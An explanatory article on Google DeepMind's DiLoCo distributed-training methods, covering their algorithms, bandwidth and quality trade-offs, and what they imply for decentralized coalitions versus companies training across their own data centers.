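# Google DeepMind's DiLoCo research and what it implies for decentralized rivals to frontier labs

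## How DiLoCo trains one model at several distant sites

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, is a method for training a single language model on groups of chips that are far apart. Ordinary training needs thousands of chips in one place, connected by very fast cables. With DiLoCo, each group trains alone for hundreds of steps at a time, and the groups then merge their results over a much slower link.

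It is unclear who gains from this. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, separates two kinds of user in its essay *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). One is a large company such as Google or Microsoft, which is building several giant data centers and could run one training job across all of them, since power on the scale of 10 gigawatts is hard to secure at a single location. The other is a loose coalition of outsiders with small data centers or even private computers, who pool spare chips over the internet to train a model none of them could train alone. DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) leans towards the first, presenting the technique as a way to train across distant data centers and use idle chips. Who gains depends largely on what each participant must own before joining, which the algorithm determines.

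### Why ordinary training keeps chips in one place

A language model consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word), and compute a gradient. The gradient contains one number per parameter, the rate at which the error would rise as that parameter increased. An optimizer then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. A large run repeats this a few hundred thousand times.

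Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work among many. In data-parallel training, the standard method, every worker (a group of closely linked chips) holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch. The workers average their gradients and all apply the same average, so the copies stay identical. This requires a lot of communication, because a gradient is as large as the model and the workers exchange one at every step, or every few hundred milliseconds, as Douillard, Feng and colleagues note in *DiLoCo* (2023).

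Whether this is tolerable depends on the bandwidth of the link between workers, which is the number of bits it carries per second, and its latency, which is the delay before they arrive. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) simulated data-parallel training and found that keeping the chips computing about 95% of the time requires roughly 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Distance also adds latency. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along the route adds a fixed delay, and that light in optical fiber travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

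The method is unworkable over home internet connections. Epoch AI estimates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

### The algorithm, step by step

In DiLoCo, each worker still has a full copy of the model, but the workers exchange updates every H steps instead of after every step. One round with M workers goes as follows.

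1. Each of the M workers receives a copy of the shared model θ and its own portion, or shard, of the training text.
2. Each worker takes H inner steps alone. These are ordinary training steps with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adapts the size of each parameter's update to them. Nothing passes between sites.
3. At step t, each worker subtracts its current model from the last shared one. The result is its outer gradient: Δ_m(t) = θ(t−H) − θ_m(t).
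4. The workers average their outer gradients: Δ(t) = (1/M) Σ Δ_m(t).
5. A second optimizer applies this average to the last shared model, in what is the outer step. It uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total b of past outer gradients: b(t) = μ·b(t−H) + Δ(t), and then θ(t) = θ(t−H) − η·[μ·b(t) + Δ(t)].
6. Every worker replaces its parameters with the new θ(t) and starts on the next H inner steps.

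Step 3 subtracts the new model from the old one because optimizers subtract gradients, so subtracting this difference moves the shared model in the direction the workers moved.

The formulas in step 5 follow *SNOO* (2025), a later study of this outer optimizer. In 2023 the DeepMind team settled on η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. With those values, the first outer step moves the shared model 1.33 times as far as the workers moved on average. If every later round pointed in the same direction, the steps would grow towards seven times the average movement. When successive rounds point in different directions, their movements partly cancel. In practice, plain averaging and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, both did poorly as the outer step, and Adam was also unstable.

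Workers exchange only parameters, and each keeps its own AdamW averages from one round to the next. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing the averages too, but this tripled the traffic and brought no significant improvement.

Despite its name, the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, as Charles, Teston and colleagues point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), so there is no guarantee in advance that an optimizer can use it well. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) partly fills this gap with a convergence analysis for Nesterov momentum in the outer step. That analysis covers only workers whose data come from the same distribution, and the evidence for DiLoCo is still mostly experimental.

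### What was old and what was new

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of training copies of a model separately and occasionally averaging them to work on parallel training from 2010. DiLoCo's structure comes from a later version called federated averaging, which was designed for mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) described it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* as a way to learn from private data without collecting it, over connections that upload a megabyte per second or less. Each phone trains a model on its own data with SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimizer), and a server averages the resulting models.

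McMahan and colleagues got a bad result when they averaged the parameters of two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters. When the networks had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. DiLoCo relies on this effect by starting every round from a shared model.

Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that for convex problems, which are much simpler than neural networks, workers that average their models only occasionally can converge at the same rate as workers that synchronize at every step. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, then generalized the averaging. They treated the average change in the clients' models as a "pseudo-gradient" and passed it to a second optimizer on the server. Their framework, FedOpt, reduces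 to federated averaging when both optimizers are SGD and the server's learning rate is 1.

DiLoCo is an instance of FedOpt that uses AdamW as the inner optimizer, Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer, and an H in the hundreds. The outer Nesterov step had a precedent, though on a one-layer network with two workers that synchronized every 20 steps. DeepMind added evidence that the combination works for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with far more steps between synchronizations. Success was uncertain in 2023, because an earlier study of image classifiers had found that local SGD lost quality with as few as 8 inner steps and 16 workers, and had concluded that the approach struggles at scale.

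### A worked example

A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 160 gigabits. If the sites share a 1 Gbit/s link, sending the model once takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 5 seconds, that is as long as 32 steps.

If the workers synchronize at every step, they compute for 5 seconds out of every 165. Their compute utilization, the share of time that chips spend computing rather than waiting, is about 3%. With H = 500, they synchronize only once every 500 steps, so they compute for 2,500 seconds and then wait the same 160 seconds, which raises utilization to about 94%.

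This estimate ignores latency and assumes that all workers finish their H steps together and that chips sit idle during the transfer, which later versions of DiLoCo avoid. It also counts only a single one-way transfer per synchronization, which understates the traffic. Charles and colleagues give a lower bound for averaging N parameters across R participants: at least one participant must handle traffic of 2N(1 − 1/R), close to twice the model's size when R is large. For eight workers that is 280 gigabits, which lowers utilization at H = 500 to about 90%. Synchronizing at every step then gives less than 2%, so the conclusion still holds. Their simulation of a 10-billion-parameter model, with faster steps of 0.8 seconds, also supports it. To reach 50% utilization, data-parallel training needs 104.8 Gbit/s, while DiLoCo with H = 300 needs 0.5 Gbit/s.

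### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on C4, a public collection of web text, with models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters. These were small even then, about a thousandth the size of the leading models. The main run used 150 million parameters, eight workers and H = 500. Each worker took 64,000 inner steps, so the workers synchronized 128 times. They measured the model's perplexity on text held back from training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model's prediction is spread across, and lower is better.

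| Method | Compute and data | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, batch 8× larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers, H = 500 | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8× as many updates in sequence | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

With the same compute and training time, DiLoCo produced a better model than data-parallel training while using a 500th of the communication. In the last row, the same compute spent on one long sequence of updates produced a better model than DiLoCo did, but took eight times as long. Eight workers running in parallel improve the model less with each batch than one worker running in sequence, and the team listed this inefficiency among the method's limitations.

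The lead over data-parallel training also looks fragile. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) repeated the experiment at Prime Intellect, a startup that later used the method for its INTELLECT-1 model. At 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached 13.73 against 13.68 for data-parallel training, which is a tie at best. The architecture differed slightly, so these figures are not comparable with DeepMind's. DiLoCo caught up only at the end of 88,000 steps, whereas in DeepMind's run it caught up at around step 64,000.

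The replication team suspected that its results differed because of the starting point. DeepMind's main run began from a model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training, while the replication began from random parameters. DeepMind had also tested starting from scratch, which raised perplexity by about 0.1. That figure slightly understates the disadvantage, because all variants ran for 88,000 steps in total, so the run from scratch kept eight workers busy for longer and used more compute.

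The team also varied H, the number of training steps between synchronizations, from 50 to 2,000. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the communication. Synchronizing more often than every 500 steps brought little benefit.

Giving each worker a different kind of text also did not hurt the final model. The team compared grouping the text into topic-like clusters, one per worker, with splitting it at random. Training progressed faster early on with the random shards, but the final perplexities were 15.02 for the clusters and 15.08 for the random shards. This matters for anyone who wants to join a training run with their own data.

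The team simulated unreliable connections by randomly dropping outer gradients. A worker whose gradient was dropped continued training from its own parameters. Even when the workers' data differed and each worker failed to communicate half of the time, final perplexity rose by only 2.1%, with some temporary spikes during training. The number of workers could also change during a run. Runs that went from four workers to eight, or from eight to four, ended at about the same quality, because quality depended far more on total compute than on when it was used.

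All of these results are perplexities, and one small experiment suggests that a model can look nearly as good on perplexity but adapt worse to later training. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight workers and H = 100, then put it through the later stages that turn a raw model into a chatbot. It scored 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing. The data-parallel version scored 33%. Switching to data-parallel training for the later stages did not recover the lost performance. The DiLoCo run may have been poorly tuned, since the gap in training loss was 0.15 to 0.20, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of about 0.05 in evaluation loss at the same size and number of workers, though with H = 30 and different data.

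### Every worker needs the whole model

DiLoCo reduces how often sites communicate, but not how much hardware each site needs, because every worker holds and trains the entire model.

DiLoCo needs more memory than data-parallel training. Douillard and colleagues (2025) count three stored numbers per parameter for data-parallel training: the parameter itself and two running averages for the optimizer. They count five for DiLoCo, which also stores the last shared model and the outer momentum. At 32 bits per number, the 10-billion-parameter model from the example needs 120 gigabytes for the first three and 200 for all five, not counting gradients and intermediate results. The last two can be stored outside the training chips, but 120 gigabytes is already more than the 80 on an Nvidia H100, a standard data-center chip. The experiments used workers with several chips even for much smaller models.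 DeepMind used machines with 16 A100 chips for models of at most 400 million parameters, and Jaghouar and colleagues gave each worker eight H100s for a model of 1.1 billion.

The need to hold a full copy of the model restricts its size, so *DiLoCoX* (2025) combines DiLoCo with pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only some of the layers. But the machines that share a copy must then pass intermediate results to one another at every step, so they again need constant communication.

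A "site" in DiLoCo is normally a cluster of data-center chips, because a home computer is too slow and cannot hold the 10-billion-parameter model in its graphics card's memory. Erdil considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model across ordinary computers because the internet is too slow and unreliable. With DiLoCo, the connection is perhaps a smaller obstacle than the computers themselves. At 60 megabits per second, transferring the model once takes about 44 minutes, and 500 training steps of 5 seconds each take about 42 minutes. A home computer that could run steps that fast would therefore still spend nearly half its time computing.

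## Streaming DiLoCo and the scaling laws: bandwidth saved and quality lost

DiLoCo makes communication rare, but each exchange is still as large as the model. In the example with 10 billion parameters, the link between sites is idle for 2,500 seconds, then carries everything at once while all the chips wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo* (January 2025), Douillard and colleagues changed how workers send their updates so that a slower link can carry them in a steady flow. Two months later, Charles and colleagues measured how much DiLoCo reduces model quality, and how that reduction depends on model size and the number of workers.

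### Sending the model in pieces

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronizes each fragment on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, the workers synchronize the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between synchronizations and the total traffic stays the same, but the largest single transfer is half the size. Douillard and colleagues chose three layers per fragment, which gives a 24-layer model eight fragments and cuts the largest transfer to an eighth.

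Workers also keep training while they communicate. When a fragment is due, each worker sends its outer gradient and receives the average τ steps later. It applies the outer optimizer to the last synchronized version of the fragment, which gives an updated version θ̃, but its own version θ has by then trained for another τ steps. The worker mixes the two: θ ← α·θ + (1 − α)·θ̃. With α = 1 the other workers' updates would have no effect, with α = 0 the worker would lose its own last τ steps, and α = 0.5 takes the midpoint.

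In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. (The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so lower is better.) Douillard and colleagues recommend at most 5 steps, because longer delays hardly improved utilization in their simulation. Two workers could also use different delays, up to about 5 steps, with little harm, which helps when one site has slower chips.

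Finally, the workers compress their outer gradients to 4 bits per number, one for the sign and three for the exponent, which keeps only the direction and the size to the nearest power of two. The receiving side adds the numbers in 32-bit precision. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality from this compression, while another common method, setting part of the outer gradient to zero, did clearly worse.

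In the 10-billion-parameter example, with H = 100 and 5-second steps, a worker now sends 40 gigabits every 500 seconds, an average of 0.08 Gbit/s. A model of this size has 48 layers in DeepMind's configuration, split into 16 fragments of about 2.5 gigabits each. A 1 Gbit/s link can send a fragment in 2.5 seconds, or half a training step, so with a delay of one step, training doesn't have to wait for the transfer. Averaging across eight workers adds traffic and raises the time to 4.4 seconds, which is still less than one step.

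### Simulated bandwidth

Douillard and colleagues estimated the savings with a simulator. They summarize the result as 1 to 5 Gbit/s for 95% compute utilization, against 100 to 300 Gbit/s for data-parallel training. The detailed figures in their appendix differ somewhat from that summary, but they show how much each change contributes:

| Gbit/s needed for 95% utilization (H = 100) | 1B parameters | 10B | 100B |
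|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 222.3 | 268.3 | 390.7 |
| DiLoCo | 23.3 | 33.9 | 49.4 |
| With fragments | 16.0 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| With fragments and overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

In the last three rows, larger models need less bandwidth because their assumed step times are longer (0.1, 0.8 and 4.9 seconds), which leaves more time to send data. A developer who adds chips to shorten the steps loses some of that advantage. The simulator doesn't model the links inside each site.

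A company that owns data centers can easily get a connection of 1 or 2 Gbit/s, and many smaller organizations can get one too. That is still around 20 to 30 times the home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

### Measured quality

Douillard and colleagues used real training runs to test whether Streaming DiLoCo produces models as good as those from data-parallel training. The models ranged from 35 million to 4 billion parameters, and most runs used two workers and an overlap of one step. At 1 billion parameters, data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.49, while Streaming DiLoCo reached 2.48 with H = 30 and 2.50 with H = 100. At 4 billion, they ran Streaming DiLoCo only with H = 100, and it reached 2.26, compared with 2.25 for data-parallel training.

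The Streaming DiLoCo paper also reports a much longer training run of the 1-billion-parameter model, on 250 billion tokens. Standard data-parallel training and Streaming DiLoCo with two workers both ended at a loss of 2.45, but Streaming DiLoCo cut the traffic between workers from 4,418 terabytes to 11. With four workers, it reached 2.47 in half as many steps. Quality therefore held up well, but two workers is the easiest case for the method.

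Synchronizing in fragments also reduces the memory DiLoCo needs on the training chips, which would otherwise be 5/3 of what data-parallel training needs. A worker needs the last shared model and the outer momentum only when a fragment synchronizes, so it can keep them in ordinary computer memory and load them onto the chips one fragment at a time. For a 100-billion-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues put the extra chip memory at 20 gigabytes on top of 1,117, or about 2%. Every worker still has to provide the 1,117 gigabytes.

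### Overlap without fragments

Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, reimplemented the overlap without the fragments and the compression. They first checked details with the DeepMind team, which had not released its code. When they trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with eight workers and a delay of 5 steps, training diverged after about 900 steps with H = 100, and after about 500 steps with H = 30 and DeepMind's outer learning rate.

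They conclude that the fragments are crucial for stability, which is plausible because merging an outdated update into a few layers disturbs the model less than merging it into all of them. But they did not run the version with fragments for comparison, and they used eight workers while DeepMind's main runs used two, so the number of workers may have contributed to the instability.

The simulation also shows that a short overlap helps little on a slow link. At 100 megabits per second, utilization was 36% with or without it, because sending the uncompressed model took about as long as 180 training steps and the overlap hid only 5 steps' worth of that time. Compression helps far more than overlap on slow connections.

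Other work tries to hide much longer transfers. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) overlaps communication with a whole round of inner steps. Applying the late average directly made the model worse, so each worker combines its own fresh outer gradient with the delayed ones from the others, which loses little quality. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues argue in *LACCO* (2026) that the workers then apply slightly different updates and can drift apart. Their method alternates between two sets of parameters, so that one can synchronize while the workers train from the other. It beat the eager version in tests with up to 500 million parameters and 16 workers.

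All of these variants still require every worker to take part in each synchronization, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo later addressed this problem.

### How the penalty changes with model size

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the result of a larger one. To find one for DiLoCo, Charles and colleagues trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with M = 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers. They used the original algorithm, without overlap or compression, and kept H at 30. They trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of compute. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size.

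They then used the fitted formulas to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with one, two and four workers. They did not test eight workers at those sizes.

| Parameters | Data-parallel | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550M | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4B | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
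| 4B | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
| 10B | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

With eight workers, DiLoCo's loss is 3.9% higher than that of data-parallel training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two workers, it is 0.7% higher at the smaller size and 0.1% lower at the larger. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data-parallel training as models grow.

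The largest runs support this less clearly. With four workers, the gap stays at about 0.3% at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters instead of continuing to shrink. The settings for the two largest models came from a formula rather than a search, which may have reduced their quality somewhat, and differences this small could also be noise.

In the M = 1 column, DiLoCo beats data-parallel training at every size, which is odd because a single worker has no others to communicate with. The two methods differ only in DiLoCo's outer step, which applies momentum to the model's net movement every 30 steps. Charles and colleagues describe this as a variant of Lookahead, an earlier optimizer that takes several quick steps and then moves a slower copy of the model in the same direction, and they attribute the gain to the infrequent momentum. It probably helps because the random part of individual steps largely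 cancels over 30 of them, so momentum builds up mainly in directions that persist.

Comparing DiLoCo with data-parallel training therefore slightly understates the quality it loses. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo with eight workers does 1.1% worse than data-parallel training but 1.5% worse than a single worker with the same outer optimizer. DiLoCo with two workers beats data-parallel training only because of that optimizer, which a company with all its chips in one building can also use.

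### Why more workers helped in 2023

Adding workers improved the model in the 2023 experiments because each new worker came with its own data and compute. Charles and colleagues got a different result because they fixed the total amount of text, so eight workers each processed an eighth of it.

*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) derives both effects in a simplified mathematical model. In this model, adding workers always helps if each keeps its batch size. If the workers share a fixed total batch, several produce more noise than one. An outsider with idle chips can therefore improve a training run by joining it, but the chips would help more inside a single large worker.

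*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the loss of quality to each worker's small batch and to when DiLoCo averages across workers. Each worker estimates AdamW's running averages from its own noisy batches, and DiLoCo averages across workers only afterwards. Data-parallel training averages across workers first, so its estimates are cleaner. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, the best total batch size grows as M^0.34, where M is the number of workers. With eight workers the total batch doubles, so each worker gets about a quarter of the batch that a single worker would have.

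Slow connections require a large H, which forces another compromise. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate infrequent synchronization better, in tests up to H = 300. Koneputugodage and colleagues saw the opposite at higher values of H. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with eight workers on 10 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 18.65 at H = 100, 22.67 at H = 500 and 28.17 at H = 1,000, against 17.53 for data-parallel training. The short run probably explains much of this. It lasted about 19,000 steps, so at H = 1,000 the workers synchronized only 19 times.

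### What 10,000 workers would cost

A coalition of outsiders might have far more than eight workers. Epoch AI estimates from the scaling-law study that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in compute, and that "naively" 10,000 workers would need 6 times as much compute as centralized training. The second number follows if every eightfold increase in workers multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, since 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6.

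The starting figure is reasonable. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, the loss with one worker (M = 1) falls as N^−0.096, where N is the number of parameters. The amount of training text grows in proportion to N, so compute grows as N², and the loss falls as compute to the power −0.048. Offsetting a 1% higher loss therefore takes about 23% more compute. By this conversion, reaching the same loss with eight workers instead of one takes 2.3 times as much compute at 35 million parameters, 1.5 times at 550 million and 1.35 times at 2.4 billion.

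The extrapolation to 10,000 workers is much weaker, because Charles and colleagues measured nothing above eight. A simple power law in M also implies the same percentage penalty at every model size, which contradicts their data. They tested such a law, and it predicted the losses at 2.4 billion parameters less well than a formula in which M changes the exponent of N. They leave the right formula as an open problem. If the penalty continues to shrink as models grow, the estimate of 6 is too high for a very large model.

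Later measurements point the other way. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, went up to 128 workers, again with H = 30 and 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the loss relative to data-parallel training, for DiLoCo and for IsoLoCo, their modified version:

| Workers | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 178M parameters | +2.4% | +4.3% | +6.8% | +10.9% | +16.5% |
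| DiLoCo, 512M parameters | +1.6% | +2.8% | +5.1% | +8.7% | – |
| IsoLoCo, 178M parameters | +0.3% | +1.7% | +3.9% | +6.3% | +9.7% |
| IsoLoCo, 512M parameters | −0.9% | −0.2% | +1.6% | +3.2% | – |

By the same conversion, moving from one worker to 64 with DiLoCo at 512 million parameters is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of nearly 6, while Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of 2.25. The conversion is rough because the two teams used different training text. But at least in small models, the reduction Epoch AI expected at 10,000 workers appears at 64.

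Model size helps here too, as the penalty at 64 workers falls from 10.9% for the smaller model to 8.7% for the larger one. Larger models also train with larger batches, which leaves more data for each worker. In the run with 128 workers, each had a batch of only two sequences of 2,048 tokens. But with 10,000 workers, even a very large run would leave each one with a batch about that small. DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI, which would give each of 10,000 workers about three such sequences.

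IsoLoCo avoids some of the quality loss by breaking each averaged outer gradient into independent directions and giving them all equal strength, so that a few dominant ones no longer determine the update. This removes more than half of the penalty at 512 million parameters and 64 workers. Horoi and colleagues tested it only up to 1 billion parameters, and at that size only with eight workers.

For now, the number of workers matters more than the distance between them. A company that splits a run across two or four data centers loses almost no quality. A coalition also does best with a few large workers, which favors members who already own clusters over those with a single machine to offer.

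## Decoupled DiLoCo and training across one company's data centers

A company that owns several data centers can connect them with fast private fiber, so it has less need to save bandwidth than a coalition of outsiders does. It may still want to split a training run across them for other reasons.

### Why a company would split a run

Limited power at any single site is one motive, but large companies already have other ways to deal with it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, expected in an older forecast that Google would use high-bandwidth fiber to combine four campuses around Omaha and Lincoln into one gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026. Those sites are only about 15 to 50 miles apart, but NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. It split the traffic between them into chunks and sent the chunks while the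 chips were computing. According to *multicluster training*, a page of online notes, OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster.

Hardware failures are a stronger reason. When one machine fails in an ordinary run, communication times out, every worker exits, and the operators restart the job from its last saved state, as Google's *What happens when one machine dies…* describes. The more chips a run uses, the more often this happens.

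A company may also have chips that it can't easily use together. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) describes Google's research as an attempt to use idle capacity across its global network of data centers. Douillard notes that new generations of chips don't reach every site at once, so some sites have older chips than others.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) removed the requirement that every worker take part in each synchronization. Workers never wait for one another. Each exchanges fragments of the model with a central program, the syncer, which holds the shared model and performs the outer step. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which are less likely to fail than the training chips.

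The experiments use 24 fragments and H = 24, so one fragment is due at every step. The procedure is as follows.

1. Each worker trains on its own share of the data. For every fragment, it counts the steps it has taken and the tokens it has processed since the last update, and it reports these counts to the syncer after each step.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until at least K workers have reported. This minimum quorum is usually K = 1, so a single working site is enough to continue.
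3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer for other workers. This is the grace window.
4. The syncer collects the fragment from every worker that has reported, gives each version a weight and combines them into one outer gradient. An absent worker gets a weight of zero.
5. The syncer applies the outer optimizer and sends out the new fragment. Each worker overwrites its own version when the new one arrives, without pausing its training.

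The grace window uses time in which the workers are training anyway. An update may take τ = 2 steps to come back, so the spare time is two step lengths minus the time it takes to reach the quorum and synchronize. With 1-second steps, a quorum after 0.5 seconds and a synchronization of 0.7 seconds, the syncer has 0.8 seconds to spare. The grace window takes up only part of that, and the rest is a safety margin.

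The weight in step 4 is the number of tokens a worker processes multiplied by its tokens per step. A worker that runs at half speed with the same batch size processes half the tokens, so it gets half the weight. A worker that takes as many steps as the others but with half the batch size gets a quarter of the weight, because its updates are noisier.

The syncer also uses a new method to combine the workers' outer gradients, averaging their lengths and directions separately and then multiplying the two results. It does this for every part of the model except the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that outer gradients from different workers are almost at right angles to one another. If M workers' gradients each have length R, their plain average has a length of only about R/√M, or 35% of R with eight workers. With plain averaging, the best outer learning rate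 therefore changes with the number of workers, which the new method is designed to avoid. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 workers, it raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6.

### Simulated failures

The team estimated the benefit by simulating clusters of up to 2.4 million chips. They assumed each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. The table gives the resulting goodput, the share of allocated chip time that goes into useful training steps. "Elastic" training drops the failed chips and continues with the rest after a pause of tens of seconds.

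| Simulated goodput | 150,000 chips | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 workers | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 workers | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

The chart in Douillard's announcement compares Decoupled DiLoCo's 88% with eight workers to 27% for non-elastic training. This exaggerates the advantage, because Google's Gemini 2.5 report had already described elastic training in 2025. Decoupled DiLoCo gets 3.3 times as much useful work from the same chips as non-elastic training, but only about 1.5 times as much as elastic training.

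The gain comes from limiting how many chips each failure interrupts. With 1.2 million chips split among eight workers, each worker has 150,000 chips and loses as much time to failures as elastic data-parallel training would on a separate cluster of that size, so both have a goodput of 88%. The abstract's "zero global downtime" means only that at least one worker is always training.

These percentages depend heavily on the failure rate, the number of chips and the length of each pause. The team chose the failure scenario arbitrarily instead of fitting it to Google's records. At 150,000 chips, eight workers raise goodput from 88% to 98%, a much smaller but still useful gain.

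### Does quality survive?

The team also trained real models, modified versions of Google's openly available Gemma 4 family, under the simulated failures. They used about a thousand chips and shrank the batch whenever a simulated failure would have removed some of the hardware.

A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 70.1 on text benchmarks and 58.7 on vision benchmarks when trained with elastic data-parallel training and no failures. When trained with Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight workers and the failure rate of a system with 1.2 million chips, it averaged 69.8 and 58.6. The announcement gives overall averages of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for data-parallel training, a difference too small to matter.

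Results were slightly less favorable with smaller training budgets. In a separate comparison without failures, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 141 billion tokens scored 68.0 on text with Decoupled DiLoCo and 67.8 with data-parallel training. On vision, the scores were 55.3 and 56.2, respectively. At 5 billion parameters and 72 billion tokens, the vision gap was 2.1 points.

The team also gave the models trained on a trillion tokens a short version of the later training that produces a chatbot, the stage at which Acker and colleagues had seen DiLoCo do badly. Decoupled DiLoCo scored much higher than data-parallel training on grade-school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and about the same on programming. It scored lower on MMLU-Pro (18.6 against 21.4), a harder version of the knowledge test that Acker and colleagues used. The method clearly doesn't ruin a model for later training, but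 a small loss of knowledge remains possible.

### Bandwidth and the four-region run

The announcement says that training across eight data centers needs 0.84 Gbit/s with Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gbit/s with data-parallel training. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with 1-second steps and 95% compute utilization. The lower figure includes compression to 4 bits per value. Without that compression, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbit/s. With 5-second steps, the requirements fall from 0.84 to 0.17 Gbit/s and from 198 to 40 Gbit/s.

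This form of compression can't go much further. In a 2-billion-parameter model with simulated failures, 4-bit numbers raised the loss by 0.09% compared with 16-bit numbers, while 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%.

In a real test, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight workers in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The connections carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which Douillard says is relatively achievable with existing internet links between data centers. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight workers in one data center.

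Douillard also says the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the data-parallel run, which a company would do for a large project. The experiment shows that Decoupled DiLoCo can hide its communication over a real long-distance network. The paper reports only the speed, so the experiment doesn't show how good the resulting model was.

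### Idle chips and mixed chips

The team tested the use of idle chips by training a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent workers and periodically adding one to twelve more, imitating a day-and-night cycle. Total compute stayed the same, so the extra workers could only shorten the run.

| Extra compute while available | Data-parallel, relative time | Decoupled DiLoCo, relative time |
|---|---|---|
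| +25% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| +50% | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| +100% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| +300% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Benchmark scores barely changed. With data-parallel training, adding a small amount of borrowed compute slowed the run, because the existing workers had to wait for each new one to receive the model and then had to synchronize with it over a slow link.

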